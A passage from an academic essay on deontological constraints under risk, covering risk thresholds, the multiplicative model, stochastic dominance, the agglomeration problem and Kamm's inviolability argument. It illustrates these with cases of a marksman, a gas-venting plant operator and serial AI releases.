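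The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different objection. In standard decision theory, the value of an outcome doesn't depend on how likely the other outcomes were. But a deontologist who thinks that Russian roulette wrongs the sleeper even when the chamber is empty may deny that the click of the empty chamber is equivalent to the click of a toy gun. If so, the wrong of risking a death is not a fraction of the wrong of killing. One could reply that recklessness is an additional wrong and still calculate the rest by multiplying the wrong of killing by its probability, though this makes the model less simple.

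Tenenbaum discusses a rule that permits killing culpable aggressors in self-defence and forbids all other killing. He says the permission applies only to someone who knows that the attacker is culpable. If the same holds for defending others, the marksman may shoot only if he knows that the skier is a murderer, not if this is merely likely.

### A risk threshold from dominance

Critics of risk thresholds often complain that any particular number is arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive a number from a principle of rational choice called stochastic dominance, which requires only that we can rank outcomes from worst to best.

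Suppose someone offers a choice of two tickets on the toss of a fair coin. One pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the other pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning at least $2, although it does worse if the coin lands heads. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Tarsney argues that nobody should choose a dominated option, because whatever good result it might have, the dominating option is at least as likely to do at least as well.

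He applies this to a man who has tickets to a big game but thinks he may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house at the same time. If he made no promise, the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. If he did promise, keeping the promise is better than both of these outcomes and breaking it is worse than both. Suppose the chance that he promised is one half. His chances of doing at least as well as each possible outcome are as follows.

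| Outcome | Chance if he paints | Chance if he goes to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 1 | 1 |
| Painting without having promised | 1 | 0.5 |
| Seeing the game without having promised | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keeping a promise | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting dominates because its chance is never lower and is sometimes higher. If the chance that he promised falls to 0.49, going to the game gives him a 0.51 chance of doing at least as well as the third outcome, against 0.49 for painting. Painting then no longer dominates, so the risk threshold is one half. The argument uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it doesn't matter whether breaking the promise is infinitely bad or only very bad. The threshold can change if he is unsure about other things. For example, if there is a one in three chance that his team will lose and he will have a miserable afternoon, painting dominates once the chance that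 he promised reaches 0.4.

This makes the threshold less arbitrary but far too lenient for killing. If the marksman's duty to shoot a murderer is as absolute as the ban on killing the innocent, dominance *requires* him to shoot a skier who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. In Tarsney's own example, a judge can ignore the constraint against punishing the innocent when the defendant has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. Tarsney recognises that the argument gives the same threshold for white lies and killing, but he offers it as a minimum to which deontologists can add stricter principles. He also notes that dominance can demand much more caution if an agent is very uncertain about the value of her options in other respects.

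The plant operator's risk of 1 in 100 is far below one half, so the simple form of the argument gives her no reason not to vent. Any constraint against venting must therefore have some other basis.

### What each rule implies for the plant

Let K be the weight an agent should give to a killing she commits, if a killing by someone else has weight 1. On an agent-neutral view, K is 1. Ana compares one killing she would commit with five by other people, so she must not kill if K is more than 5.

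On the multiplicative model, the operator multiplies both sides by the probability of death, which is 1 in 100 for the bystander and for each of the five people she would protect. She must not vent if

K × 0.01 > 5 × 0.01

The probability cancels, which leaves K > 5 again. It would also cancel if every risk were one in a million. More generally, on this model she may not act if K times the risk she would impose exceeds the total risk she would prevent. So if the constraint against killing is agent-relative, the constraint against imposing risk is agent-relative to the same degree.

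However, other benefits can override the constraint more easily when the risks are small. Suppose that K is 8. Killing one person to stop five killings is then worse than refusing by 3, so a further benefit would have to matter as much as preventing three killings to justify it. Venting is worse than refusing by only 0.03, so a benefit as important as preventing a 3 in 100 chance of one killing would be enough to justify it. This helps to explain why someone may drive to the shops even though she gives extra weight to the small risk that her own driving will kill somebody.

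A finite K can't make a constraint absolute, because preventing enough killings will always outweigh it. An infinite K would forbid every act with any chance of killing, as Positive Probability does. Some philosophers therefore cap how much good can count in favour of an act. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, and saving lives never counts for more than 100, however many are saved. A person may then never do what is certain to kill someone, no matter how many lives it would save, but she may take up to a 10 per cent chance of killing someone if she would save enough lives.

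If killings by other people fall under the same cap, the probability no longer cancels. Ana may not kill one person, however many killings that would stop. But the operator may vent, because her 1 in 100 chance of killing counts as only −10, and stopping thousands of other operators from imposing the same risk can be worth nearly 100. This view is absolutist about killing but not about risk. Its defenders must explain why saving one person should count for less because others are saved too. Lee-Stronach defends caps of this kind by arguing that the value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong to achieve it. On this account, the happiness of a society counts for little in favour of torturing a child to produce it.

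A risk threshold gives a different pattern. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000 and the constraint is absolute above it. The operator may not vent to stop five others, or even fifty, from each imposing a 1 in 100 risk. If we reduce all the risks to 1 in 2,000, she may vent even if that stops only two of them. The agent-relative ban applies at full strength above the threshold and not at all below it, although reducing all the risks equally doesn't change her share of the total.

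It is hard to accept that the constraint applies at full strength to a small risk. Suppose that the five other operators will certainly kill their victims unless the operator stops them by giving one bystander a 1 in 100 chance of death. Under the threshold rule, she must let the five people die. Under the multiplicative model with a K of 8, she compares 0.08 with 5 and vents. A defender of the threshold could allow enough good to override the constraint, but unless the amount needed depends on the size of her risk, the rule will still treat a 1 in 100 chance of killing like a certain killing.

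Tenenbaum's approach has no K to multiply. Venting presumably counts as endangering the bystander, so under the rules above only a very significant good can justify it. This protects the bystander without requiring the operator to minimise the number of people anyone endangers. But she still has to judge whether protecting five people from a 1 in 100 risk is a significant enough good. She could consistently decide that it is and still think that Ana must not kill one person to stop five killings. So on this approach, the strictness of the constraint against killing doesn't determine the strictness of the constraint against endangering.

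In the same-victim version, venting replaces a rival's 5 per cent risk to the bystander with a 1 per cent risk. The multiplicative model compares K × 1 per cent with 5 per cent, so it again forbids her to vent if K is more than 5. If K is 8, she must leave the bystander in five times as much danger because of a constraint that is supposed to protect him. This conflicts with the ex ante Pareto principle, which says roughly that we should choose one option over another if it gives each person better prospects.

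A risk threshold doesn't explain the case any better. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000, the operator may not vent. If it is 2 in 100, she may, but only because the risk she imposes is small, and the threshold would also let her impose that risk on someone who gained nothing. The most natural fix is to apply K only to risks that leave someone worse off than he would otherwise have been. The extra weight would then apply in the different-victim version but not here.

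### One death or a billion

Suppose one act has a one in a million chance of killing one person and another has a one in a million chance of killing a billion people. The probability of killing someone is the same, but the expected number of deaths is one-millionth for the first act and 1,000 for the second. A risk threshold based only on this probability treats the two acts alike.

In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) says that absolutists can give adequate guidance about risk if they ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. But in *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) objects that someone who treats all small probabilities as zero will be indifferent between a small chance of killing one person and a small chance of killing a billion, when she should prefer to risk killing one. A defender of risk thresholds can partly answer that other moral reasons still apply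 below the threshold, even though the constraint doesn't, and a billion deaths are much worse than one.

Those other reasons, however, may be entirely agent-neutral. Suppose the risk threshold is 1 in 500,000, and two people are each about to impose a 1 in a million risk of death on a different billion people. A third person could stop them both by imposing the same risk on another billion. If only the number of expected deaths matters below the threshold, she should do it, even if she would be forbidden to kill one person to stop two killings. It is odd for the constraint to protect the one person and not the billion. The multiplicative model avoids this result because it compares K × 1,000 with 2 × 1,000 and forbids both acts if K is more than 2.

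One could lower the risk threshold as the number of possible victims rises, but Tenenbaum counts such a threshold as a version of the multiplicative model. Tarsney thinks that deontologists who want constraints to depend on both the probability and the seriousness of a violation will be pushed towards weighing expected values, and so towards losing much of what makes their view distinctive.

Barrington suggests rounding the expected weight of a violation instead of the probability. Suppose an agent multiplies the number of people she might kill by the probability and rounds the result to the nearest hundredth. A one in a million chance of killing one person rounds to zero, so ordinary costs and benefits determine whether she may act. The same chance of killing a billion people comes to 1,000, so the constraint applies. Rounding also helps when every option carries a serious risk. If one option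 is very slightly riskier than another but would cure billions of headaches, both will usually round to the same number, and the agent may choose the cure.

But rounding only moves the threshold. The operator's 1 in 100 chance of killing one bystander is just large enough to count if she rounds to the nearest hundredth, but it becomes zero if she rounds to the nearest tenth. Barrington says the right unit depends on the context, which leaves open whether any constraint applies to the operator.

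Tenenbaum has to explain why severity matters without multiplying it by probability. In his example, a man charges children $20 to pet his llama. A girl called Laura would be very upset if it spat, but he can let her pet it because he knows it won't. He then learns that she has an allergy that would leave her in agony for the rest of her life if the llama spat on her. Now he probably ought to refuse, although the llama is no more likely to spit than before. The multiplicative model explains this easily. Tenenbaum suggests that, with the higher stakes, the man may no longer know that the llama won't spit, so letting Laura pet it would now count as endangering her. Tenenbaum admits that he can't settle whether knowledge works this way. It seems simpler to say that the man knows as much about his llama as he did before, but needs the chance of spit to be smaller because the harm would be worse.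 A deontologist can accept this and still deny that a one in a million chance of killing a billion people is exactly as wrong as killing a thousand.

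## Do one agent's many small risks add up to a violation?

Suppose the marksman now faces two skiers, coming down different paths. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and the marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. He still believes he ought to shoot murderers but never the innocent, and his risk threshold is 5 per cent, so he must be at least 95 per cent certain his target is guilty. He is 96 per cent certain about each skier, and whether one is guilty has no bearing on whether the other is. So he ought to shoot the first skier, and he ought to shoot the second. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92 per cent. If he shoots both, he has about an 8 per cent chance of killing someone innocent, which is above his threshold.

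Smith and Jackson devised the two-skier case to show that risk thresholds lead to contradictory advice. It illustrates the agglomeration problem, in which acts that are permissible individually may be impermissible together. They add that the marksman might be a good enough shot to kill both skiers with one bullet. That single act would have an 8 per cent chance of killing someone innocent, so a rule that assesses acts one at a time would let him kill the skiers with two bullets but not with one.

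### Which theories have the problem

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows that the problem affects every theory that gives one consideration lexical priority, so that it outweighs any amount of another. Absolute constraints are one example. Another is Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Huemer imagines a donor who could give $20,000 to the poor or split it between two struggling artists who each need $10,000 to keep working. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is slightly too low to take priority over helping the poor, so each gift would be a mistake. But the chance that at least one of them will produce a masterpiece is high enough, so the donor should make both gifts.

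The donor's case conflicts with a principle that Huemer calls "Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right", since each gift would be a mistake but making both would not. The skier case conflicts with the matching principle for permissible acts, "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", which says that an agent may perform two acts together if each is permissible regardless of whether she performs the other. Suppose a bomb-disposal officer can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but will set it off if she cuts both. She may cut either wire, but this is not a counterexample, because she may not cut the red wire if she also cuts the blue one. The skier case meets the principle's condition, since shooting one skier doesn't change what happens if the marksman shoots the other.

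Huemer's solution is to give up lexical priority and adopt the multiplicative model. Suppose that killing an innocent skier matters as much as letting 100 people die. A 4 per cent chance of killing an innocent skier then counts as much as letting 4 people die, which is fewer than the ten the shot would save. Shooting both skiers doubles both numbers, to 8 and 20, so the verdict stays the same.

### Can a better threshold solve it?

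Lee-Stronach proves that some kinds of absolutism cannot avoid the problem. He considers theories on which the possible outcomes of an act and their probabilities settle whether it is absolutely forbidden, regardless of what else the agent could do. Suppose that such a theory has a verdict on every morally significant act, and that it forbids some acts that might violate a constraint and permits others. It must then draw a fixed line on some measure of risk. With enough permissible acts, the combined risk will cross that line. If we describe them as separate acts, they are all permissible, but if we describe them as one course of action, it is impermissible. So the theory contradicts itself if it also holds that the verdict on someone's conduct shouldn't depend on how we describe it. (The proof assumes that performing one of these acts doesn't change the moral features of the others.)

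A second impossibility result concerns situations in which every option exceeds the permitted threshold. A theory of this kind forbids them all, even if one is clearly less wrong than the rest.

Lee-Stronach also shows that two kinds of rule can satisfy his conditions. Both allow comparisons between an agent's options. Under the first, the agent must minimise expected wrongdoing and may consider other benefits only to break ties. This rule is consistent but extremely strict. Barrington describes a man called Gary who would follow such a rule by staying at home until he starved, because driving to work would slightly raise his chance of killing someone.

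The second kind of rule caps how much good can count in favour of an act. To apply the cap, we need to know whether it covers single acts or sequences of acts. In the earlier example, a killing counts as −1,000 and saving lives counts for 100 at most. An act with a 6 per cent chance of killing someone then counts as −60, so it is permissible if it saves enough people. Two such acts together count as −120, so the agent may do both if the cap applies to each act separately, but not if it applies to the pair. In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) says that his solution using caps needs a principled account of whether to assess single acts or sequences.

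### Constraints owed to individuals

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend risk thresholds differently in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*. They argue that the dilemma disappears if a constraint rests on what an individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to being shot only if the chance that he is innocent is more than 5 per cent. For each the chance is 4 per cent, so neither can object. Nobody bears the combined 8 per cent risk, because the pair is not a further person with a right of its own. The marksman may therefore shoot both, whether with one bullet or two.

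As Lee-Stronach points out, this reply works only if the marksman owes his duty to particular people. If he owes it to whoever turns out to be innocent, shooting both skiers still has an 8 per cent chance of violating it. But the reason for the reply is that each person has his own complaint, and that fits a duty owed to particular people.

Two cases show where the individualist reply succeeds and where it fails. Suppose an engineer runs 1,000 tests, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person. Each test might endanger a different person, or they might all endanger the same person. The chance of at least one death is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5 per cent. Now suppose a company releases 20 AI systems, one after another, and each release has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.995^20, also about 9.5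 per cent.

| Series of acts | Chance that anyone dies | Risk to each person exposed | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tests, each endangering a different person | 9.5% | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 tests, all endangering one person | 9.5% | 9.5% | 0.095 |
| 20 releases, each endangering everyone | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% of the population |

(Expected deaths are slightly lower in the second row than in the first because one person can die only once.)

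Suppose the risk threshold for each individual is 1 in 1,000. If the engineer endangers a different person each time, nobody's risk comes near the threshold, and the individualist can say the whole series is permissible. But if the same person bears the risk of every test, his total risk passes the threshold at the eleventh test. He can surely object to a 9.5 per cent chance of being killed, even if each test adds only a small part of that risk.

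Huemer anticipated this difficulty but thought it might be less troubling than the original problem, because people less often have to consider several acts that endanger the same person than several that endanger different people. Lee-Stronach takes it more seriously. In one of his cases, a doctor treats one patient for three conditions, and each treatment carries an acceptable risk of harming her, but the combined risk is unacceptable. The AI releases have the same structure, except that everyone is in the patient's position. If the threshold is 1 per cent, two releases give each person a risk just below it, and the third raises the risk to about 1.5 per cent. So the company can't use the individualist reply to justify treating each release separately. The reply even explains what is wrong with the series, since every person alive can object to the total risk.

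An individualist must therefore deny that these acts are independent. The third release is like the second wire, because whether it is permissible depends on whether the first two happen. Huemer rejects this kind of move because it would forbid almost any system of criminal justice. Suppose that courts convict people only when the chance of innocence is below 1 in 20,000, a thousandth of the risk the marksman accepts. In a million convictions, they could still expect to punish nearly 50 innocent people and would be almost certain to punish at least one.

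However, this objection adds together risks to different defendants. If we add only the risks to the same person, someone who stands trial once faces a risk below 1 in 20,000, and the courts may keep holding trials. So in the best version of the individualist reply, we sum the risks an agent imposes on each person separately.

Huemer's strongest objection to individual limits remains. A soldier in a just war can end it by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can end it by having a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroying it with a nuclear missile. Each city has a million innocent residents. Either way, he will save many times more lives than he takes. If nobody may face more than a 10 per cent risk of being wrongly killed, the soldier may not shoot the brother but may destroy a city. That is absurd,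 so a constraint on risk can't depend only on how likely each person is to die.

### The act, the plan, the policy or the lifetime

Even if we add only the risks to the same person, we have to decide which of the agent's acts to include. Tarsney would assess each choice separately, and he counts choices by what the agent can control independently, not by her bodily movements. The marksman who kills both skiers with one bullet still makes two choices, because he could have spared either of them. So he may use one bullet if he may use two. But if he can only shoot both or neither, he has one choice, with an 8 per cent chance of killing someone innocent, so he must let twenty people die. Tarsney admits that it is very counterintuitive for the same shot to be permissible only if the marksman could have shot the skiers separately.

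Assessing choices one at a time also makes a risk threshold easy to evade. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000 and the operator at the industrial plant wants to vent gas that has a 1 in 100 chance of killing a bystander. She could release it in twenty bursts, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing him. Every burst is below the threshold, but his total risk is still about 1 in 100.

We could stop her by assessing the plan instead. The operator intends all twenty bursts, so she must count them together. But another operator might decide each morning to release one more burst, without ever planning all twenty. It seems better to hold an agent responsible for the series she can reasonably foresee, whether or not she has planned it. A company that expects to release a new AI system every few months could not then excuse itself by saying it had approved only the next one.

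This approach has to account for what people learn as they act. If the gas acts at once and the bystander has survived ten bursts, those bursts can no longer kill him, and the remaining ten carry a risk of about 1 in 200. An operator who considered only the next burst would always find the risk acceptable. But the marksman may never find out whether the first skier was innocent. After he fires both shots, there is still an 8 per cent chance that he has killed someone innocent.

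Patrick Hawley proposed a rule that covers combinations of acts. An agent first rules out any option, including doing several things, that is too likely to violate a constraint, and then chooses the best remaining option. Under this rule, the marksman would shoot one skier and leave the other group to die. Lee-Stronach objects that the rule may leave an agent with no options. Suppose a doctor must give each of thirty patients drug A or drug B. Each has a 90 per cent chance of responding to A and a 10 per cent chance of responding to B, and the wrong drug does harm. If everyone gets A, the chance that at least one patient is harmed is about 96 per cent. If the rule excludes options with more than a 95 per cent chance of violating a constraint, the doctor may not give everyone A. But she may not give anyone B either, because it is more likely to harm them. Yet A is the better drug for every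 patient. Here too the problem comes from summing risks to different people.

A policy is a natural unit to assess for whoever sets it, such as a legislature or a company's board. It suits a juror less well, because she decides one case and has little control over the others. If we assess a juror's whole lifetime instead, the standard of proof will vary with her record. Huemer imagines that one jury needs only a 95 per cent probability of guilt while another needs 99 per cent, because it has already convicted another defendant with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Tarsney calls the general idea a lifetime "moral risk budget" and finds it implausible.

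Adding only risks to the same person would remove the difference between the juries, but a lifetime is still too long a period to add over. Suppose that each time someone makes toast, she imposes a 1 in a billion risk of death on her neighbour, and that the risk threshold is 1 in 500,000. If she makes toast every morning, she will reach the threshold in about five and a half years, and would then have to give up toast or move house. To avoid this, a defender could let the threshold rise with the benefits of the whole series, but the threshold would then work much like the multiplicative model.

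On that model, we don't need to choose between assessing each release and assessing the whole series. If the benefits of each release outweigh its risks, the benefits of twenty releases outweigh their combined risks, provided that benefits and risks both add up. Someone who thinks the whole series is too dangerous for what it achieves must accept that at least one of the releases is too.

### Splitting the outcomes

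A risk can also fall below a threshold if we divide up its possible outcomes rather than the act. Barrington describes two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a missile. Each missile has a 0.4 per cent chance of going astray. If Boris's does, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside. If Doris's does, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 civilians inside or one with 101. If each commander ignores any possibility with a probability below 0.3 per cent, Boris must take the danger into account, but Doris can ignore both of hers, because each has a probability of only 0.2 per cent. Dividing the outcomes further could bring each one below the threshold, however dangerous the test was.

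Barrington argues that lowering the threshold as the division becomes finer doesn't escape the problem. Under his own proposal, Filtered Maximization, the agent rules out any act whose violations have an expected seriousness above a limit, then chooses the best remaining act. Boris can expect to kill 0.004 × 100 = 0.4 civilians, and Doris can expect to kill 0.002 × 99 + 0.002 × 101 = 0.4, so the two tests get the same verdict.

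This is a good answer to the problem about outcomes, but in its basic form it still allows the operator to vent in bursts, since each burst has a low expected number of deaths. One could instead resist Lee-Stronach's proof by saying that a series can have moral features that its parts lack, a reply he mentions and associates with Tenenbaum. Perhaps one burst is a trivial risk but twenty amount to endangering the bystander. But this brings back Tenenbaum's difficulty with long series of tiny changes.

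### Whose risks should an agent add?

Suppose twenty companies each release one AI system instead of one company releasing twenty. The public faces the same 9.5 per cent risk. But if each agent adds up only her own risks, and the threshold is 1 per cent, the single company violates the constraint at its third release while none of the twenty companies violates it. The single company therefore has a reason to split itself into twenty. This way of adding up risks makes the constraint agent-relative in a further respect, because how much risk an agent may impose depends on how much she has imposed or will impose, not on what others do.

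If an agent had to count the risks other people impose, she might be unable to act because of something a stranger did yesterday. Huemer finds this implausible, and points out that juries would have to demand ever greater certainty as other juries convicted more people. The objection is weaker when the risks fall on the same person. If two companies have already exposed everyone to nearly a 1 per cent risk, it isn't absurd to say that a third should hold back. But the third company would then be limiting a total that everyone contributes to, which is closer to an agent-neutral aim than to the constraint against killing.

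Tarsney tests the difference between one agent and many with a series of cases. A thousand people each run a 1 in 100 risk of killing a different innocent person to save ten others. Someone innocent will almost certainly die, but Tarsney thinks that if one of them may act, all of them may. He then imagines that one person runs all thousand risks over her lifetime, then that she runs them all at once, and then that she does so by choosing once to press a single button. Next, the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and in the last case she also knows their names. If none of these changes matters, she may knowingly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, and the constraint isn't absolute.

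Someone who adds up each agent's own risks will object as soon as one person takes over from the thousand. An individualist has no reason to object then, because each potential victim still faces a risk of only 1 in 100, but will object when she learns the victims' names, because ten particular people then face certain death. Tarsney replies that the individualist's view lets her kill people as long as she avoids finding out who they are. Tarsney himself would object when a thousand choices become one, because he thinks constraints are relative to choices as well as to agents. On this view, a person may not tell a lie now even to prevent herself from telling five later.

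If Tarsney is right, an agent's other choices are no more relevant to what she may do now than other people's choices are. Anyone who adds up an agent's own risks therefore has to explain why her other risks are relevant. Suppose that two operators could each stop five colleagues from imposing a 1 in 100 risk of death on five people. To do so, either would have to impose a 1 in 2,000 risk of death on the same bystander, and the threshold for each agent is 1 in 1,000. The first operator has already exposed him to a slow-acting chemical that has a 1 in 1,200 chance of killing him, while the second has never endangered him. If we add up each operator's own risks, the second may impose the new risk but the first may not. Yet the bystander would be in the same danger whichever operator acted.

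## Do explanations based on the victim's standing extend to risk?

The bystander at the plant has little reason to care which operator endangers him or what else she has done in her life. Some defenders of constraints reason from the victim's perspective. They think Ana may not kill one person to stop five killings because of that person's standing, not because of Ana's relation to her own acts. If they are right, whether the constraint extends to risk depends on what sort of standing people have.

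### One permission lowers everyone

Frances Kamm, who has done most to develop this view, explained how she came to it in an interview with Voorhoeve, *Frances Kamm* (2009). Other philosophers had tried to solve the paradox of deontology by pointing out that Ana would be the one doing the killing. Kamm imagined that she herself had planted a bomb that would kill five people, and that she could stop it only by killing someone else. She would be the killer either way, and killing the one would leave her with fewer victims. Killing the one still seemed wrong to her, so she looked for an explanation in the victims rather than the agent.

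She starts from the idea that one measure of a person's worth is what others may do to him. Suppose Ana may kill the sixth person to stop the five killings. Nothing sets him apart from the five, and any protection he has comes simply from being a person. So others may also kill any of the five, or anyone else, in similar circumstances. The permission would lower the status of all six people, including the five whom the killing would save. If Ana may not kill him, all six have what Kamm calls inviolability, the moral status of a person whom others may not harm in certain ways even to prevent more such harms.

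This status doesn't depend on how many people die. Woollard (2008) explains in *Intricate Ethics and Inviolability* that a murderer does not make his victim any less inviolable, since nobody was allowed to kill the victim. Only a change in what is permissible could do that. This gives Kamm an answer to Nozick's question of why nonviolation shouldn't be the goal. Ana could reduce the number of violations by killing one person, but she could not make anyone more inviolable.

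Kamm accepts that numbers matter. She thinks that if Ana could protect either one person or five others from murderers without harming anybody, Ana should protect the five.

### Being worth saving

Shelly Kagan objected that inviolability is only one way for a person to matter. Another is saveability, which depends on how much others may or must do to save her. If Ana may kill one person to save five, everyone is less inviolable but more saveable than if she may not. So Kamm has to show that inviolability reflects a higher status than saveability.

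Kamm replied to Voorhoeve that saveability shows a person's status only if it measures what others should do to save her as an individual. Someone might give up a valuable jug to save a large number of knick-knacks, but that wouldn't make each knick-knack precious. Kamm thought a better test would be how great a loss, short of death, one may impose on somebody to save a single drowning person. Voorhoeve answered that we can still learn something about the value of each knick-knack from how many it takes to justify giving up the jug.

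Woollard gives a more serious reply, using a principle she calls Save. It forbids killing people or letting them die unless preventing their deaths would burden the agent too much or would mean that at least as many others die. Save would require Ana to kill one person to save five, yet it protects each person as an individual, just as a constraint on killing does. Kamm can't object that Save compares numbers of deaths, because her own view does the same when an agent must kill either one person or five. Woollard concludes that Kamm has shown how a concern for victims can justify forbidding agents to minimise violations, but not that we should prefer a constraint on killing to Save.

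Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen makes the related criticism that permission to minimise violations need not lower people's overall status if something else raises it enough. A defender could insist that people's worth depends on inviolability in particular, but anyone who doubted the constraint would have no reason to agree.

Burri (2015), in *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*, defends the status approach but accepts Kagan's point. She suggests asking which status fits the kind of creatures we are, instead of which would make us most important. People are rational beings who plan their own lives, and strong rights against interference give each of them almost exclusive authority over her own body and mind. This seems the better defence, because someone whom others would kill to save is well protected, but that protection gives her no say over what happens to her.

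### Does it follow that people have this status?

In *On Defending Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling (1998) raise a different problem for Thomas Nagel's version of the argument. Nagel says it is bad when someone harms a person, and a further evil if morality permits it. Since we would all be worse off without rights, he concludes that there are rights. Nagel admits this is a curious way to argue, since things aren't usually true just because it would be better if they were, but he thinks it may be acceptable in ethics.

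McNaughton and Rawling disagree. They argue that if people are not inviolable, no human effort can make them so, and that the value of being inviolable doesn't explain why they would be. They also doubt that people would be worse off without rights. More people might suffer violence in a world with rights, because rights limit what decent people may do to stop violent ones. Weighing this harm against the value of inviolability would be the sort of trade-off that deontologists want to avoid. McNaughton and Rawling prefer W. D. Ross's view that some duties are basic and do not rest on the value of anything else.

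This criticism applies less to Kamm than to Nagel. When Voorhoeve asked why we shouldn't raise our status further by forbidding even more, she said that we don't make our status, but either have it or don't, given what we are. So she need not infer that people are inviolable from the fact that it would be good if they were. But she also said she could not yet explain what makes people inviolable, although she suspected it had something to do with being rational. Her argument therefore relies on our prior judgement that Ana must not kill, and makes sense of that judgement more than it proves it.

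The same limit applies to risk. One can't argue that people have a right against small risks on the grounds that such a right would make them even more inviolable. By that reasoning, people would have the highest status if others were forbidden to impose even the slightest risk on them, such as by making toast nearby.

### Whose hands are dirty?

Bruns thinks the paradox of deontology contains two puzzles, and that most solutions deal with only one. The first is Scheffler's puzzle about rationality, which a deontologist can answer by appealing to some value other than fewer killings. That answer raises the second puzzle, which is how anyone could decently care about this other value while more people are about to die. An agent who refuses to kill because she wants to keep her hands clean can seem self-absorbed. Bruns argues that an agent who refuses because of the other person's standing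 does not have this fault, and that what people may do to us has priority over what happens to us.

He therefore treats the constraint as agent-neutral. It gives everyone the aim that nobody kill, even to prevent more killings, so a passer-by may have a reason to stop Ana if she tries to kill. A rule to minimise killings is also agent-neutral, but it would require Ana to kill.

The hardest case for this view involves a villain, the Joker, who is using a runaway trolley to kill five people. Bruce could stop it by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge. If he doesn't, his sidekick Robin will stop it by pushing two men off another bridge. Bruce can't ensure that nobody kills. If he must still refuse to push, it seems that he has to give priority to his own conduct, which would make the constraint agent-relative. Bruns replies that Bruce has no permissible way to stop Robin, because the heavy man's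 status rules out pushing him. He compares this to being unable to walk through a wall. On this comparison, Bruce can refuse without giving priority to his own conduct, just as someone blocked by a wall doesn't have to think that it matters more than the walls that block other people.

A rule can therefore be agent-neutral by the formal test and still forbid Ana to kill one person to save five. Similarly, if the bystander's standing forbids the operator to endanger him, she may not vent to stop her five colleagues, whether the rule is agent-relative or agent-neutral. The more important question is whether people have any such standing against being put at risk.

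### Is anyone inviolable against risk?

Driving gives us a reason to doubt that explanations based on the victim's standing extend to risk. Drivers are allowed to endanger other people, often for trivial reasons. If a person's status depends on what others may do to him, then nobody has full inviolability against risk, and letting the operator vent could not take it away.

However, nobody is fully inviolable against killing either. Kamm thinks that a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people onto a side track where it will kill one, but may not push someone in front of it. Inviolability comes in degrees and protects people against particular kinds of treatment. The permission to drive therefore doesn't show that people have no protection against other risks.

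Russian roulette suggests that explanations based on the victim's standing extend to risk at least in part. If someone plays it on a sleeper for fun and the gun does not fire, the sleeper is wronged but not harmed. That wrong is easier to explain if the constraint rests on his status, which depends on what others may do to him and not on what happens to him. If people were allowed to play roulette on him for fun, he would be someone whom others may use as a toy, whether or not the gun fired. The paper *Risky Killing* (2017) similarly grounds rights in moral status and holds that risks count objectively against an act.

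This argument works best when an agent uses the person at risk or has no justification to offer him. The roulette player has no justification to offer the sleeper, whereas a careful driver can tell a pedestrian that the pedestrian also benefits from living where people may drive.

It is less clear that endangering someone treats him as having the *same* low status as killing him does. A rule that allowed people to give someone a 1 in 100 chance of death for the sake of strangers would make him less inviolable, but surely not by as much as a rule that allowed them to kill him would. So the status argument supports a constraint that is stronger against greater risks, but it does not determine how much stronger.

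Kamm mentions an idea of Judith Jarvis Thomson's that could help. Before infringing someone's right in order to help others, we compare his loss with each of the others' losses separately. This test gives fairly sensible results when applied to the risks at the plant. Venting would expose the bystander to a 1 in 100 chance of death, and each of the five others faces the same chance. None of them has more at stake than he does, so the operator may not vent. If the five will certainly die unless she vents, each has a hundred times as much at stake as he does, and she probably may.

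But comparing people one at a time leaves out how many of them there are. Suppose the operator could spare a million people a 1 in 100 risk of death by imposing the same risk on one bystander. On this comparison she should still refuse, and if she did, we should expect 10,000 deaths.

### Endangering one person for others

In the different-victim version of the plant case, Kamm's argument about killing applies to risk almost unchanged. If the operator may expose the bystander, who was safe, to a 1 in 100 chance of death to protect five others from the same risk, then he is someone whom people may endanger for the good of others, and so are the five. This is true whether or not the gas kills him. So if people are inviolable against risks of this size at all, the operator may not vent the gas.

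Kamm's principle forbids more than using people, so it may forbid what she does even though she doesn't use the bystander. His presence does nothing to stop her colleagues, and she would be glad if he were somewhere else. In *The Trolley Problem and Aggression* (2016), Kamm considers a person who sets off a bomb that drives a trolley away from five people and also kills someone nearby. Kamm thinks this is wrong even though turning the trolley is not. When the trolley turns, its moving away from the five is itself their being safe. The bomb is a separate device that causes them to be safe and also kills someone.

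Woollard explains that, for Kamm, turning the trolley only substitutes one person for the others, while setting off the bomb subordinates him to them, because it puts the means of saving them above his life. The operator's gas resembles the bomb, since she creates a new danger to make other people stop. It would presumably be worse if she needed a victim because the five colleagues would stop only on seeing somebody breathe the gas. Woollard adds that, as Kamm herself notes, it isn't clear that subordination can support every detail of Kamm's principle.

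Kamm also believes that the person on the side track may send the trolley back, even if turning it was permissible and sending it back will kill the five. By similar reasoning, the bystander at the plant may close the vent if he can reach it.

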